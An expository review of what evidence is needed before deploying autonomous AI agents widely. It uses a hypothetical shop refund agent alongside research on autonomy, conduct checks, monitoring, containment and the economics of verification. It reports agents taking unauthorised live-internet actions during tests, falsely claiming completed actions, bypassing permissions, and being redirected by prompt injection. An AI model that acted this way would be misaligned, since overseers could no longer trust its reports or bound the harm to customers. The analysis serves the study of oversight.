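# Verification Requirements for Deploying Autonomous AI Agents Widely

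## Agents, controlled deployment and verification defined

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Most of the evidence that agents work comes from settings where somebody limits their actions, watches them closely or can undo their mistakes. Whether organisations can use agents widely outside such settings, without mechanisms to check what the agents do, remains an open question. Answering it requires careful use of terms because the literature uses "agent", "autonomy" and "verification" in several senses.

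*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement over "agent" back to the 1970s and compares two current company definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Tools are the more practical criterion because an outsider can observe them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Requiring the system to pursue a goal over several steps as well narrows the term slightly. Under this narrower definition, neither a chatbot that only answers questions nor a program that makes one look-up and stops is an agent.

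### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on text to produce more text. The model cannot act on the world by itself, so it relies on surrounding software, which engineers call the harness. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. When the model's reply names a tool, the harness runs that tool and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.

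In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the field, Zhu and Cai (2026) write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. They use this notation because people routinely credit or blame the model for what the whole system did. Changing the harness's commands can change the results even when the model stays the same.

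Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day, worth $50 on average, and puts an agent in charge of them. The agent has five tools. It can look up an order, send a one-time code to the phone number on file, issue a refund, write to the customer, and hand the case to an employee. The shop's policy has four rules:

- confirm the customer's identity before opening the account or paying anything;
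- refund only items delivered in the last 30 days;
- return money only to the original means of payment;
- send anything above $200 to an employee.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent sends the code, receives the right answer, looks up the order, and finds that the kettle cost $50 and came nine days ago. It then issues the refund and writes to the customer. Each of the four tool calls could go wrong separately.

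The shop can write the $200 limit into the model's instructions, which the model may fail to follow, or program the payment service to reject larger sums, which enforces the limit whatever the model produces. Zhu and Cai recommend separating three stages, in which the model proposes an action, the harness checks whether policy allows it, and the service that carries it out gives final authorisation. An agent's permissions are the actions that the last two stages allow.

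Zhu and Cai's literature review covers work up to 31 August 2026. By then, agents could operate ordinary computer interfaces, edit code, delegate work to other agents, and control robots and laboratory equipment, but public evidence did not establish that they could work reliably unattended in open settings. They had spread furthest in programming. Using data up to April 2026, Anthropic found in a report on its coding agent, Claude Code, that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

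### Autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does between one human decision and the next. The refund agent has little autonomy if an employee approves each payment and a lot if the shop only reads a weekly total, even though the model is the same. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) distinguishes four levels of autonomy. Applied to the refund agent, the lowest level is one where it recommends a refund and an employee decides. At the second level, it proposes a plan and carries it out after approval. At the third, it pays within its limits and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At the fourth, it handles everything within its limits and reports afterwards.

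An agent's autonomy depends on how it is deployed as well as on the model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate this by keeping the model and the user's request fixed and changing only the user's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out a procedure in which organisations assess what an agent can do and use the result as one input in deciding how much autonomy to allow it. Anthropic's data also suggest that autonomy depends on more than the model. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew smoothly between October 2025 and January 2026, whereas an increase driven purely by capability should have jumped with each new model.

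Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that no standard measure of autonomy exists. They also point out that an agent gains autonomy only when people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly, and that each human decision removed is one fewer chance for someone to notice a mistake.

### What makes a deployment controlled

In a controlled deployment, somebody deliberately limits the agent's users, tools, permissions or consequences, and somebody has the job of noticing and undoing errors. At least six limits are involved, and they move independently. Take two trials the shop might run:

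| Limit | Public drafting service | Staff trial with real money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Any customer | 20 employees |
| Tools | Order look-up, draft replies | All five tools |
| Spending | None | $200 per refund |
| Reversibility | An employee can discard any draft | The shop can reclaim a payment, but not an e-mail |
| Supervision | An employee approves every reply | A manager reads the log on Fridays |
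| Duration | One message at a time | A month on the same credentials |

The shop could call either one a controlled pilot. Strangers, including dishonest ones, can write to the drafting service, but it cannot move money. In the staff trial, the agent moves real money with almost no supervision, but only trusted people can write to it. Even if both go well, the shop will not have seen the agent handle strangers and money together.

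Real deployments show a similar mixture. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool calls for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks of system health averaged 1.1 and 8.0. These scores are a model's rough judgements, useful mainly for comparing one action with another, but they show that agents can have more autonomy in low-risk tasks than in high-risk ones.

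A limit can also be specified without being in place. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models under test had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines online while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The people running the tests believed the environment was closed. Zhu and Cai caution that Anthropic's report establishes that failures occurred in those tests, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

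Wide deployment is use across many organisations and tasks, where the limits are looser or the people who tested the agent no longer set them. The second condition matters even if nobody means to loosen the limits. For example, a shop that buys the refund agent from a supplier chooses its own spending cap, connects its own order system and writes its own policy, and the supplier may never have tested that combination.

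### Verification and its three objects

The usual definition of verification, from the quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015, is confirmation, with objective evidence, that something fulfils specified requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats this definition in its glossary entry *verification*. For agents, objective evidence has to exclude the agent's own description of what it did. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable when evidence outside the model's narrative can establish whether it succeeded, followed policy and caused important side effects. Verification of an agent therefore means producing evidence, independent of the agent's own account, that an output, an action or a system meets a stated requirement.

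Validation is a separate matter. NIST ties it to intended use: does the thing do what its owners need, in the place where they need it? If thieves learn to exploit the shop's 30-day rule, an agent that applies the rule perfectly passes verification while the refund scheme fails validation. (The NIST glossary also lists "verification" in the sense of confirming who a person is. For the refund agent, "identity check" avoids the confusion.)

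An output check tests whether a finished piece of work is correct, and it doesn't require knowing how the agent produced it. For the kettle refund, someone compares the payment provider's ledger with the order record and confirms that the kettle was delivered nine days earlier and that $50 went back to the card that paid for it.

A conduct check tests whether the agent stayed within its authority throughout a run. Tuan and Sanyal formalize this with an operational envelope, which consists of a set of permitted actions Π, a domain scope Σ, safety properties Φ, governance constraints Γ and a level of autonomy. A run complies only if, at every step i, the action a_i belongs to Π, the situation s_i lies within Σ, and every property in Φ and every constraint in Γ holds. One violation fails the whole run, however good the result. For the refund agent, Φ would include the rule that the identity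 check comes before any account access, and the evidence would be the timestamps in the logs of the code service and the order system.

An agent's conduct includes what it tells people. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide an agent's actions into reading, writing (changing a record) and communicating. They then make four comparisons: the rules against what the agent did, the rules against what it said about them, the data it retrieved against the data it reported, and its actions against what it said it did. A refund agent fails the second comparison if it pays correctly but tells the customer that the shop never refunds opened goods, when no such rule exists.

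An agent may overstep because it misreads its task or because of prompt injection, in which text placed in material it reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents with agents, which define a further category called a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed and that compromise the operator's controls. (The documents use the term "super intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports, an executive order tells agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".) If a refund agent paid a stranger because of instructions hidden in a message,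 the payment would fall outside the agencies' definition because an attacker directed it, but the agent would still fail a conduct check.

System assurance is evidence about how often and how badly an agent fails across a class of tasks. At 1,000 requests a day, a 1% error rate means ten wrong decisions daily, and a check on one kettle gives the shop almost no information about that rate. Even a run of good results may not reveal a weak spot. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a sanctions list in shadow mode, alongside the normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly and missed two matches. A test simulation then traced the misses to a conversion rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average also cannot distinguish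 an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

### Evaluation, monitoring, containment and oversight

People often mistake four related activities for verification. Each can contribute to it, but an organisation can carry out all four without verifying anything.

Evaluation measures how an agent performs on chosen tasks. It might find, for example, that the refund agent resolves 79% of test cases. Evaluation becomes verification when the shop has stated its requirements in advance (say, no payment without an identity check in 5,000 varied cases) and the tested configuration is the one in use.

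Monitoring means watching an agent while it works. It produces records, which somebody must compare with a requirement to verify the agent's behavior. Tuan and Sanyal object that monitoring after deployment allows intervention only once harm has happened. The objection is fair for a payment to a thief, but less so for an unusual pattern that an employee spots early. Anthropic's argument for monitoring, which is compatible with this objection, is that tests before release cannot show how people will use an agent.

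Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach. The October practices recommend giving an agent the fewest privileges it needs and allowing connections only to approved addresses. The shop's $200 cap is also containment. It prevents a $5,000 mistake but not a wrong refund of $150, so it limits the damage without showing that any particular refund was right. The cap itself also needs to be verified, because limits can fail unnoticed, as with the test machines that had an unsuspected internet connection.

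Human oversight, or a human in the loop, means that a person approves, reviews or can interrupt the agent's actions. Zhu and Cai list several points at which that person could be involved and note what each one misses. For example, someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong account number filled in later, and someone shown every tool call may overlook the one that matters among hundreds, even before fatigue sets in. An employee who approves a refund based only on the agent's summary is supervising the agent but not verifying its work, which would require independent evidence such as the order record. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that guidance from the US and four allied governments also names monitoring, accountability and human oversight separately.

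### Hard cases

If the agent skips the identity check and pays $50 to someone who happens to be the rightful customer, the output check passes but the conduct check fails. The failure matters even though nobody lost anything, because the agent could not know who was writing and would have paid anyone with a stolen order number.

Cao and colleagues call such a case a corrupt success and measured how common it is. They ran three models as service agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks, and counted a success only if the agent also passed their four comparisons, respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes no longer counted, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Mistral-Large-3's fell from 0.68 to 0.16, below that of Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it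 had beaten on outcomes alone.

These percentages predate newer models, so they are no guide to the agents of late 2026. The count also gives the same weight to a misquoted rule as to a forbidden payment. But the cause of the gap remains, because a test that inspects only the final state still gives both kinds of success the same mark. Conduct checks, in turn, are only as good as the written requirement. Cao and colleagues found that some task definitions in the benchmark left out legitimate ways of doing the job, so a reasonable agent could lose marks.

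Next, an agent that reports its own success. "Your refund is on its way" is a statement to verify, and it may be false without any intent to deceive. In the airline tasks Cao and colleagues saw GPT-5 repeatedly promise an action after the customer had confirmed it and then never make the tool call. A call can also fail silently. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing the records of agents' runs, describes an airline agent that received full marks for its final state although it had not looked at the reservation again after cancelling it. The cancellation had in fact gone through. Had it not, the agent would have reported success anyway. (The re-check came from the auditing tool's own predicted plan, so this was a lapse of good practice more than a proven breach of the airline's rules.)

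The Mitiga executive in TechRadar advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs that the receiving system writes and the agent cannot access. His company works in security, so he has an interest in giving this advice, but it also follows from the definition. An agent can still help with its own verification. For example, it can supply a payment reference for an employee to look up with the payment provider. The evidence is then the provider's record, regardless of who pointed to it.

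The third case is a second AI system that approves the first one's work. Whether that counts as verification depends on what information the second system can access. If it receives only the first agent's summary, it can judge only whether the summary is coherent. Zhu and Cai add that two copies of one model, or two models with the same training data and the same misleading context, tend to make the same mistakes. An AI reviewer that itself queries the payment ledger and the identity log is much better able to verify the work.

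The judge model's error rate also needs checking. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge all three agents, including GPT-5 itself. They gave it the policy, the correct answers and the full transcripts, then checked 150 randomly chosen judgements by hand and confirmed 134 of them (89%). That is accurate enough to estimate how common violations are, but it would be a poor basis for releasing individual payments.

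### Technical and institutional barriers

Obstacles to wide deployment are either technical or institutional. An obstacle is technical if it would remain under ideal rules, contracts and incentives, because no known method removes it. It is institutional if it would remain even with all the methods working, because nobody is required, paid, trusted or authorised to use them.

Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised both technical and contractual problems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they worried about reconstructing incidents, a problem better contracts would not solve, since an AI system may behave differently when investigators repeat the same conditions. They also wanted contracts to state who must notify whom after an incident, which advances in computer science would not settle.

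The lack of an agreed test for agents is partly a technical problem. Even if every shop, supplier and insurer were ready to adopt a common test tomorrow, they would still have to decide what to put in it. Lassiter and Bent note that a system that calls tools, one that pursues a long objective and one that adapts over time need different evaluations, and that no standard repository of methods exists. Tuan and Sanyal tried generating test cases automatically from formal descriptions of an industry's rules. Their cases covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, leaving more than half untested. The common approach of inventing customer personas covered 33.1%. Their method's advantage over simply prompting a model for test cases was not statistically significant after correction.

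Part of the verification problem is institutional. Standards for aviation software, medical-device software and cars require structured verification before release, but Tuan and Sanyal find no equivalent for company agents in regulated industries. Without one, even a perfect test could go unused, or each supplier could keep choosing its own test.

The relative weight of the two parts depends on the task. The refund agent's rules are easy to state and the logs already exist, so a test for "no payment before the identity check" mostly needs someone to write it and someone else to insist on it. Fair treatment of customers is harder to test. Zhu and Cai use it as an example of a goal that no single machine check can capture, and even a willing regulator would not yet know what to prescribe for it.

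## Does wide deployment require verification?

The claim that organisations can deploy agents widely without verification can mean that they already do so, that they benefit from doing so, or that doing so is acceptable. Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the third.

Companies do deploy AI without checking all of its work. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, an article from MIT's business school, writes that coding tools can produce more code than any reviewer can realistically audit, and that companies often release it anyway. Some users also let coding agents act without step-by-step approval. Employers cannot check AI use they don't know about, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, cite research on employees who hide from their managers how much of their work AI does.

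A practice can be common because it is safe or because its harms fall on people other than those who use it. Identifying who an error harms helps distinguish these cases.

### When skipping the check pays

In a hypothetical version of the refund agent, an error lets a stranger into a customer's account. Errors occur in 1% of cases, and each costs the shop $500 in stolen store credit, staff time and compensation. An employee can check a case against the order record and the identity log for $6. In this example, the check catches every error before it does harm.

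Without the check, the shop expects to lose 1% of $500, or $5, per request. The check costs $6, so skipping it saves $1 per request. At 1,000 requests a day, the shop saves $1,000, even though it lets in ten strangers.

Now suppose that each error also costs people outside the shop $500, because the thief uses the customer's details elsewhere. The expected loss is now $10 per case, so the $6 check is worth paying for. But the shop bears only $5 of that loss, so it still has no financial reason to check. Without checks, the shop and the outsiders are together $4,000 a day worse off than if the shop checked every case.

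The barrier here is institutional, because the check works but nobody has a reason to pay for it. The shop would choose to run the check if the error rate rose above 1.2%, if the check cost less than $5, or if the shop had to bear more than a fifth of the outsiders' losses.

The result also depends on the check catching every error. A check that caught 60% of errors would prevent $6 of loss per case, which equals its cost. One that caught fewer would cost more than the losses it prevented, even counting the outsiders' losses.

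### Costs across a whole economy

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu model the same conflict across an entire economy. They place all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, ordered by how hard they are to automate, and give each task i two costs.

The cost of automating task i is c_A(i) = i / K, where K is computing power and includes accumulated knowledge. Doubling K therefore halves the cost of automating every task.

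The cost of verifying task i is c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S, where w is the wage, S is the checker's stock of experience, and t(i) is the feedback latency, or the time until the task's true outcome is known. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, whereas a bad investment may take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, not only the inspection time, because the person who signs off remains answerable until the outcome is known.

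A firm automates a task if c_A(i) is below the wage. It can afford to verify the task if c_H(i) is below its verification budget B, the most it will spend on checking. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones. The examples below are invented.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example from the shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Refunding a kettle, where the ledger shows the result at once |
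| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Flagging customers as likely fraudsters, where the innocent ones quietly leave |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a returned kettle, which either boils water or doesn't |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Rebuilding a supplier's trust after a dispute |

The verifiable share, s_v, is the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Suppose that agents can do 60% of tasks more cheaply than people, and that people can afford to verify 40% of tasks, all of them among that 60%. The verifiable share is then 40%. The runaway risk zone is the other 20%, which agents can do more cheaply but people cannot afford to verify. If computing power grows until agents can do every task more cheaply, the verifiable share stays at 40% but the runaway risk zone grows to 60%, even though no agent has become less reliable.

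People's ability to verify work can also decline. In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and fades at a constant rate. If agents take over half the routine work and people don't replace it with practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of verifying every task doubles. Hiring better experts may not help, because an expert with twice the experience may check twice as fast but charge three times as much.

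Firms may deploy agents in the runaway risk zone if they don't pay for all the harm that results. Catalini and colleagues write the harmful output as X = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L. In this formula, L is the amount of agent work deployed, s_v is the verifiable share of that work, and τ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intended. A firm pays a price ℓ for each unit of X, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost reputation. It raises its verification budget until another dollar of checking saves only a dollar of these payments. If ℓ is zero, checking saves the firm nothing and the budget falls to the minimum. The refund shop is an intermediate case because it pays for half the damage.

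A firm also has an incentive to check too little, because its checks produce tools, precedents and safety knowledge that help others but that it cannot charge for.

### What the model leaves open

The propositions imply that more computing power widens the gap between what agents can do and what people can check, but they don't establish how wide the gap is today or how fast it grows. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, but acknowledge that a fuller treatment would let the wage and the budget change. Holding the budget fixed matters because a few expensive failures could lead insurers or courts to push it up. They also describe their section on over-deployment as a sketch and leave the full formal treatment to a later version.

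In the model, only verifiable agent work adds to the economy's productive capacity, so a correct refund that is too expensive to check adds nothing. Yet in the shop's case, 990 of 1,000 unchecked decisions are right, and those customers get their money. The $6 example counts only the errors as losses, which is fairer to the shop, and the shop still has a reason to check too little.

In the core model, a firm also either can or cannot afford to verify a task, whereas real firms check some cases and not others. If the riskiest 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily cases contained eight of the ten errors, checking those 100 would cost $600 and save the shop $4,000, without any change in the law. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to start sampling as agents do more work, but the four zones don't account for it.

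They find some support for the model in history. The first widely used AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that wrote short pieces of code, all of which produced output a person can check in seconds. But this history also fits the simpler explanation that the technology could do these things first.

### The argument against unverified deployment

If the shop's errors hurt only the shop, skipping the check would be a business decision like any other. The argument that wide deployment without verification is unacceptable therefore rests mainly on losses to other people. It runs as follows:

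1. Agents make errors or exceed their authority at rates that matter at volume.
2. Wide deployment removes the limits that kept the consequences small.
3. Somebody must therefore bound the losses, and only verification gives grounds for believing that the bound holds.

**Error rates.** Cao and colleagues found that at least 27% of apparent successes in simulated service tasks failed closer checks, which supports the claim for the models they tested. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list possible harms, including deleted files, leaked data and unauthorised payments, but don't give rates for them. The claim doesn't depend on a high error rate, because 1% is enough at the refund agent's volume.

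As agents improve, some checks will become redundant. In the refund example, once the error rate falls below 0.6%, checking every case costs more than it saves, even with the outsiders' losses included.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require. They cite a study that found that improving a model's "reasoning" made it more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned. They also argue that some failures come from flexibility, because an agent that serves many people will meet conflicting needs. Their first argument weakens as models improve, and the study's finding about particular models may not hold for later ones.

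A more durable answer is that somebody has to find out whether the error rate is below 0.6%. That takes system assurance, because a few good cases and the supplier's confidence can't establish it. It can therefore be sensible to stop checking each refund when agents improve, but only once someone has verified the system well enough to know that they are better. Volume matters as well, because an agent with a tenth of the error rate and ten times the requests still lets in ten strangers a day.

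Wide deployment loosens the limits on agents partly by definition, but the claim that the consequences grow as a result needs an argument. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that has access to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner, but could also drain the account. They add that operations that look safe individually can combine in harmful ways.

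One counterargument is that most of what agents do is reversible. An employee can cancel a mistaken store credit in seconds, and a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend designing systems so that people can reverse any action that changes something. They also recommend giving agents only the privileges they need and adding circuit breakers that stop operations when a safety threshold is crossed.

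Reversible design reduces losses, but someone has to notice an error before reversing it. The delay matters because a shop may recover money from an honest customer's card a month later, but a thief will have emptied the account that afternoon. Feedback latency in the Catalini model measures how long an error stays hidden. Some actions cannot be reversed at all, such as disclosing a customer's address to a stranger.

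It also doesn't help much that *most* actions are reversible. If 99 of every 100 actions are easy to undo and the remaining one discloses personal data, that one may cause almost all the lasting harm.

Someone might agree that losses must be limited but deny that this requires verification. The main alternatives are liability, containment and market feedback.

A shop that has to pay for the harm it causes will take care without anyone prescribing how. In the example, the shop will run the check if it has to pay a little over a fifth of the outsiders' losses. But a customer whose details leaked has to discover the theft and then trace it to this shop, even though other firms hold the same details. If only one victim in ten manages that, the shop expects to pay outsiders just $0.50 per case, even if it is liable for all their losses. Adding its own $5 loss brings the total to $5.50, which is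 less than the $6 the check costs, so the shop keeps skipping it.

Containment comes closest to replacing checks on the agent. A payment service that rejects refunds above $200 and stops paying at $60,000 a day limits direct losses whatever the agent does, without anyone inspecting refunds. But the shop pays out about $50,000 in honest refunds a day, so a daily limit that allows those would also allow $50,000 in dishonest ones. A spending cap also doesn't prevent address leaks.

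Somebody also has to verify that the spending cap works, as the case of Anthropic's test machines showed. A cap is still easier to test than an agent because it is ordinary software with a simple rule, so containment reduces the work of verification.

Of the possible substitutes for verification, Narayanan and Kapoor trust market feedback most. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to make business sense, and they expect regulation to fill the gaps. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these results. However, the sample is small, and regulators were involved throughout, including in the decision to take away Cruise's licence.

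In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that market forces were arguably insufficient in the case of social media. Harm from a social media feed is so difficult to attribute that researchers still dispute the effects, whereas after a car crash people can usually tell whose product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once.

The refund agent resembles both. Customers complain within the hour when it wrongly refuses them a refund but keep quiet when it wrongly pays one, and the victim of a data leak may never find out. If the shop adjusted the agent based on complaints alone, it would make the agent more generous but no more accurate. The market for agents has a similar weakness. Catalini and colleagues expect that buyers will be unable to tell carefully verified agents from reckless ones, so cheap unchecked products will drive out better ones.

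Each substitute, then, still needs someone to detect errors, and liability and market feedback also need someone to trace those errors to their source. This is verification, though it doesn't have to happen before every action or be done by the deployer. For example, it can consist of a tested spending cap and a weekly check of sampled refunds against the order record. The argument therefore rules out only wide deployment in which nobody can find out how much harm the agent does to outsiders.

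### Must verification come first?

Writers who disagree about agents often disagree less about whether anyone should verify them than about when, and about who will make it happen.

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) oppose fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. Such agents are at the top of a five-level scale. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The refund agent is at the fourth level, where the developers decide which tools exist and the model decides which to use, when and how. Mitchell and colleagues do not oppose agents at this level. They prefer "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control, and they call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their intended limits and cannot override human constraints.

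The scope of the paper's objection depends on the words "beyond predefined constraints". If they apply, the paper objects to removing an agent's limits. But its table of levels leaves them out and describes the top level simply as a model that creates and runs new code. Coding agents do that routinely, often inside a restricted environment, so on this reading the paper objects to a large and popular class of products.

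Mitchell and colleagues support their argument with a qualitative review of products and research, organised around fourteen values such as privacy and accuracy. They conclude that risks to people rise with autonomy, and they find no clear benefit in full autonomy. Others argue that complete autonomy would help researchers understand human intelligence, or that far more capable AI could help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even then. The review makes it plausible that risk rises with autonomy, but it does not measure the risk at any level of autonomy.

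Mitchell and colleagues also recall an incident in 1980, when American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake. They conclude that people must keep control. The incident is at least as good an argument for independent evidence, since an officer with only one screen could not have known that it was wrong.

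In the 2026 paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend the demand to ordinary agents. They argue that reviewing finished outputs misses too many errors. Testing before release cannot make up for this, because developers design agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence in advance. Thorough tests of multi-step behaviour are also too expensive for most deployers. They conclude that people must assess an agent's actions while it runs, which makes verification continuous. They also doubt that people can do this well, though the approach depends on it.

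Narayanan and Kapoor see less urgency, but they do not defend unverified deployment. Their methods of control include pre-deployment and periodic audits, monitoring, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification. They also accept that companies race to the bottom on safety when others bear the cost, as happened with American steamboats, mines and meatpacking, and that regulation can end such races by making companies pay. They agree with Catalini and colleagues on this mechanism but expect it to matter less often, because they think that companies will usually have enough reason to control AI properly and that its use will spread slowly enough for institutions to respond.

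The answer therefore depends partly on whether adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation would be harder if adoption outpaced it, but say they had seen no such case in consequential tasks. The share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity has since more than doubled within months. This is some evidence against slow adoption, but it is not conclusive because a project can use an agent only for trivial changes.

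Defenders of iterative deployment argue more strongly for early release. A developer releases a system to some users, learns from what goes wrong, and widens its use in steps. The best argument for this approach is that nobody can foresee every failure. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to react nimbly to unforeseeable effects instead of relying on prediction or trying to prevent all harm, which they call resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they criticise restricting who may have powerful AI because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The same reasoning counts against trusting any one test before release.

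Catalini and colleagues give another reason in defending AI models that anyone may download and run. They argue that each new setting is a natural experiment, and that a wide variety of deployments reveals failures that a developer would miss in its own few deployments.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi start from the same premise, that no test before release can cover everything, but conclude that agents need closer supervision. The two positions are compatible if early deployments are small and somebody records what goes wrong, but they conflict if the number of users grows faster than the evidence. Catalini and colleagues mention thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. When effects take that long to verify, use expands again before the results of the last expansion are known.

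Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the one before. Crashes made failures hard for those developers to miss. A shop that wanted to expand its refund agent in the same way would have to look for errors itself, for example by comparing a sample of payments with the order records before each increase in volume.

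## What controlled deployments have shown

Agents have done useful work in controlled deployments, mostly in short runs with a person checking the results. There is much less evidence about agents that work unchecked for long stretches, partly because few organisations use them that way.

Companies rarely publish how they run their agents, so *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) relies on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the interviewed teams had an agent in production and six were running a pilot. The main survey results come from 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day.

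### Short runs and narrow permissions

Among the surveyed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. The refund agent's four tool calls for the broken kettle would fall within both ranges if each call counts as a step. Developers on 16 of the 20 interviewed teams also fix the order of tasks in advance. One insurance agent has some freedom within each task, but it always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

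About 93% of the agents serve people, and the rest serve other software. Employees are the main users of 52% of the agents, and outside customers are the main users of 40%. The interviewed teams said they often start with employees because mistakes do less harm inside the company and a colleague can step in. Even customer-facing agents usually help an expert, who makes the final decision. Speed is rarely a reason to skip the expert's review, since two-thirds of respondents accept waits of minutes or longer.

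The teams also restrict what their agents can change. Six give their agents read-only access, so an agent that investigates an outage writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Three let the agent work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system, and test its changes before adopting them. One team built its own software layer between the agent and the company's tools. Another gives the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but admits that the agent can get around them when tools and documents have conflicting settings.

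### How teams judge their agents

Pan and colleagues asked how deployed agents are evaluated, and only 31 people answered. Twenty-three of them (74%) use human evaluation, 16 use a second language model as a judge, and 13 use fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and their answers don't show which one each team relies on most. The data therefore don't support the paper's claim that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation".

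Every interviewed team that uses a model as a judge also has people review some of the work. The judge scores its confidence in each answer, and experts check the low-confidence answers plus a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, experts would miss errors in answers that the judge scored with high confidence.

Few teams could say precisely how often their agent fails. Fifteen of the 20 have no benchmark (a set of test cases with known correct answers). Instead, they compare versions on live users, collect feedback and monitor the results. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with the software or people that would otherwise do the job. Teams therefore check many outputs but gather little evidence that the system as a whole is reliable.

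Part of the reason is technical. Teams in regulated fields found no public data to test on and spent months having experts label their own. The insurance agent's developers learn of some errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late, while developers of coding agents get feedback much sooner.

### What developers find hardest

The survey also asked developers to rank five groups of problems, and only 29 answered. Eleven (38%) ranked "core technical performance" first, five (17%) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3%) chose transparency and governance.

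Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle, but their top-ranked category also includes speed, computing costs and the ability to serve more users, so the ranking doesn't show how much reliability matters on its own. The interviews are stronger evidence. Several teams said that their tests missed important cases and that errors became more common as tasks grew more complex. Others had to narrow what the agent did because it had to work with old systems and their security rules.

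The ranking may understate institutional barriers because the respondents build agents, while other people in their companies approve, insure or audit them. The survey is also likely to miss the companies where these barriers matter most, since a project that the legal department stopped would not appear among deployed systems.

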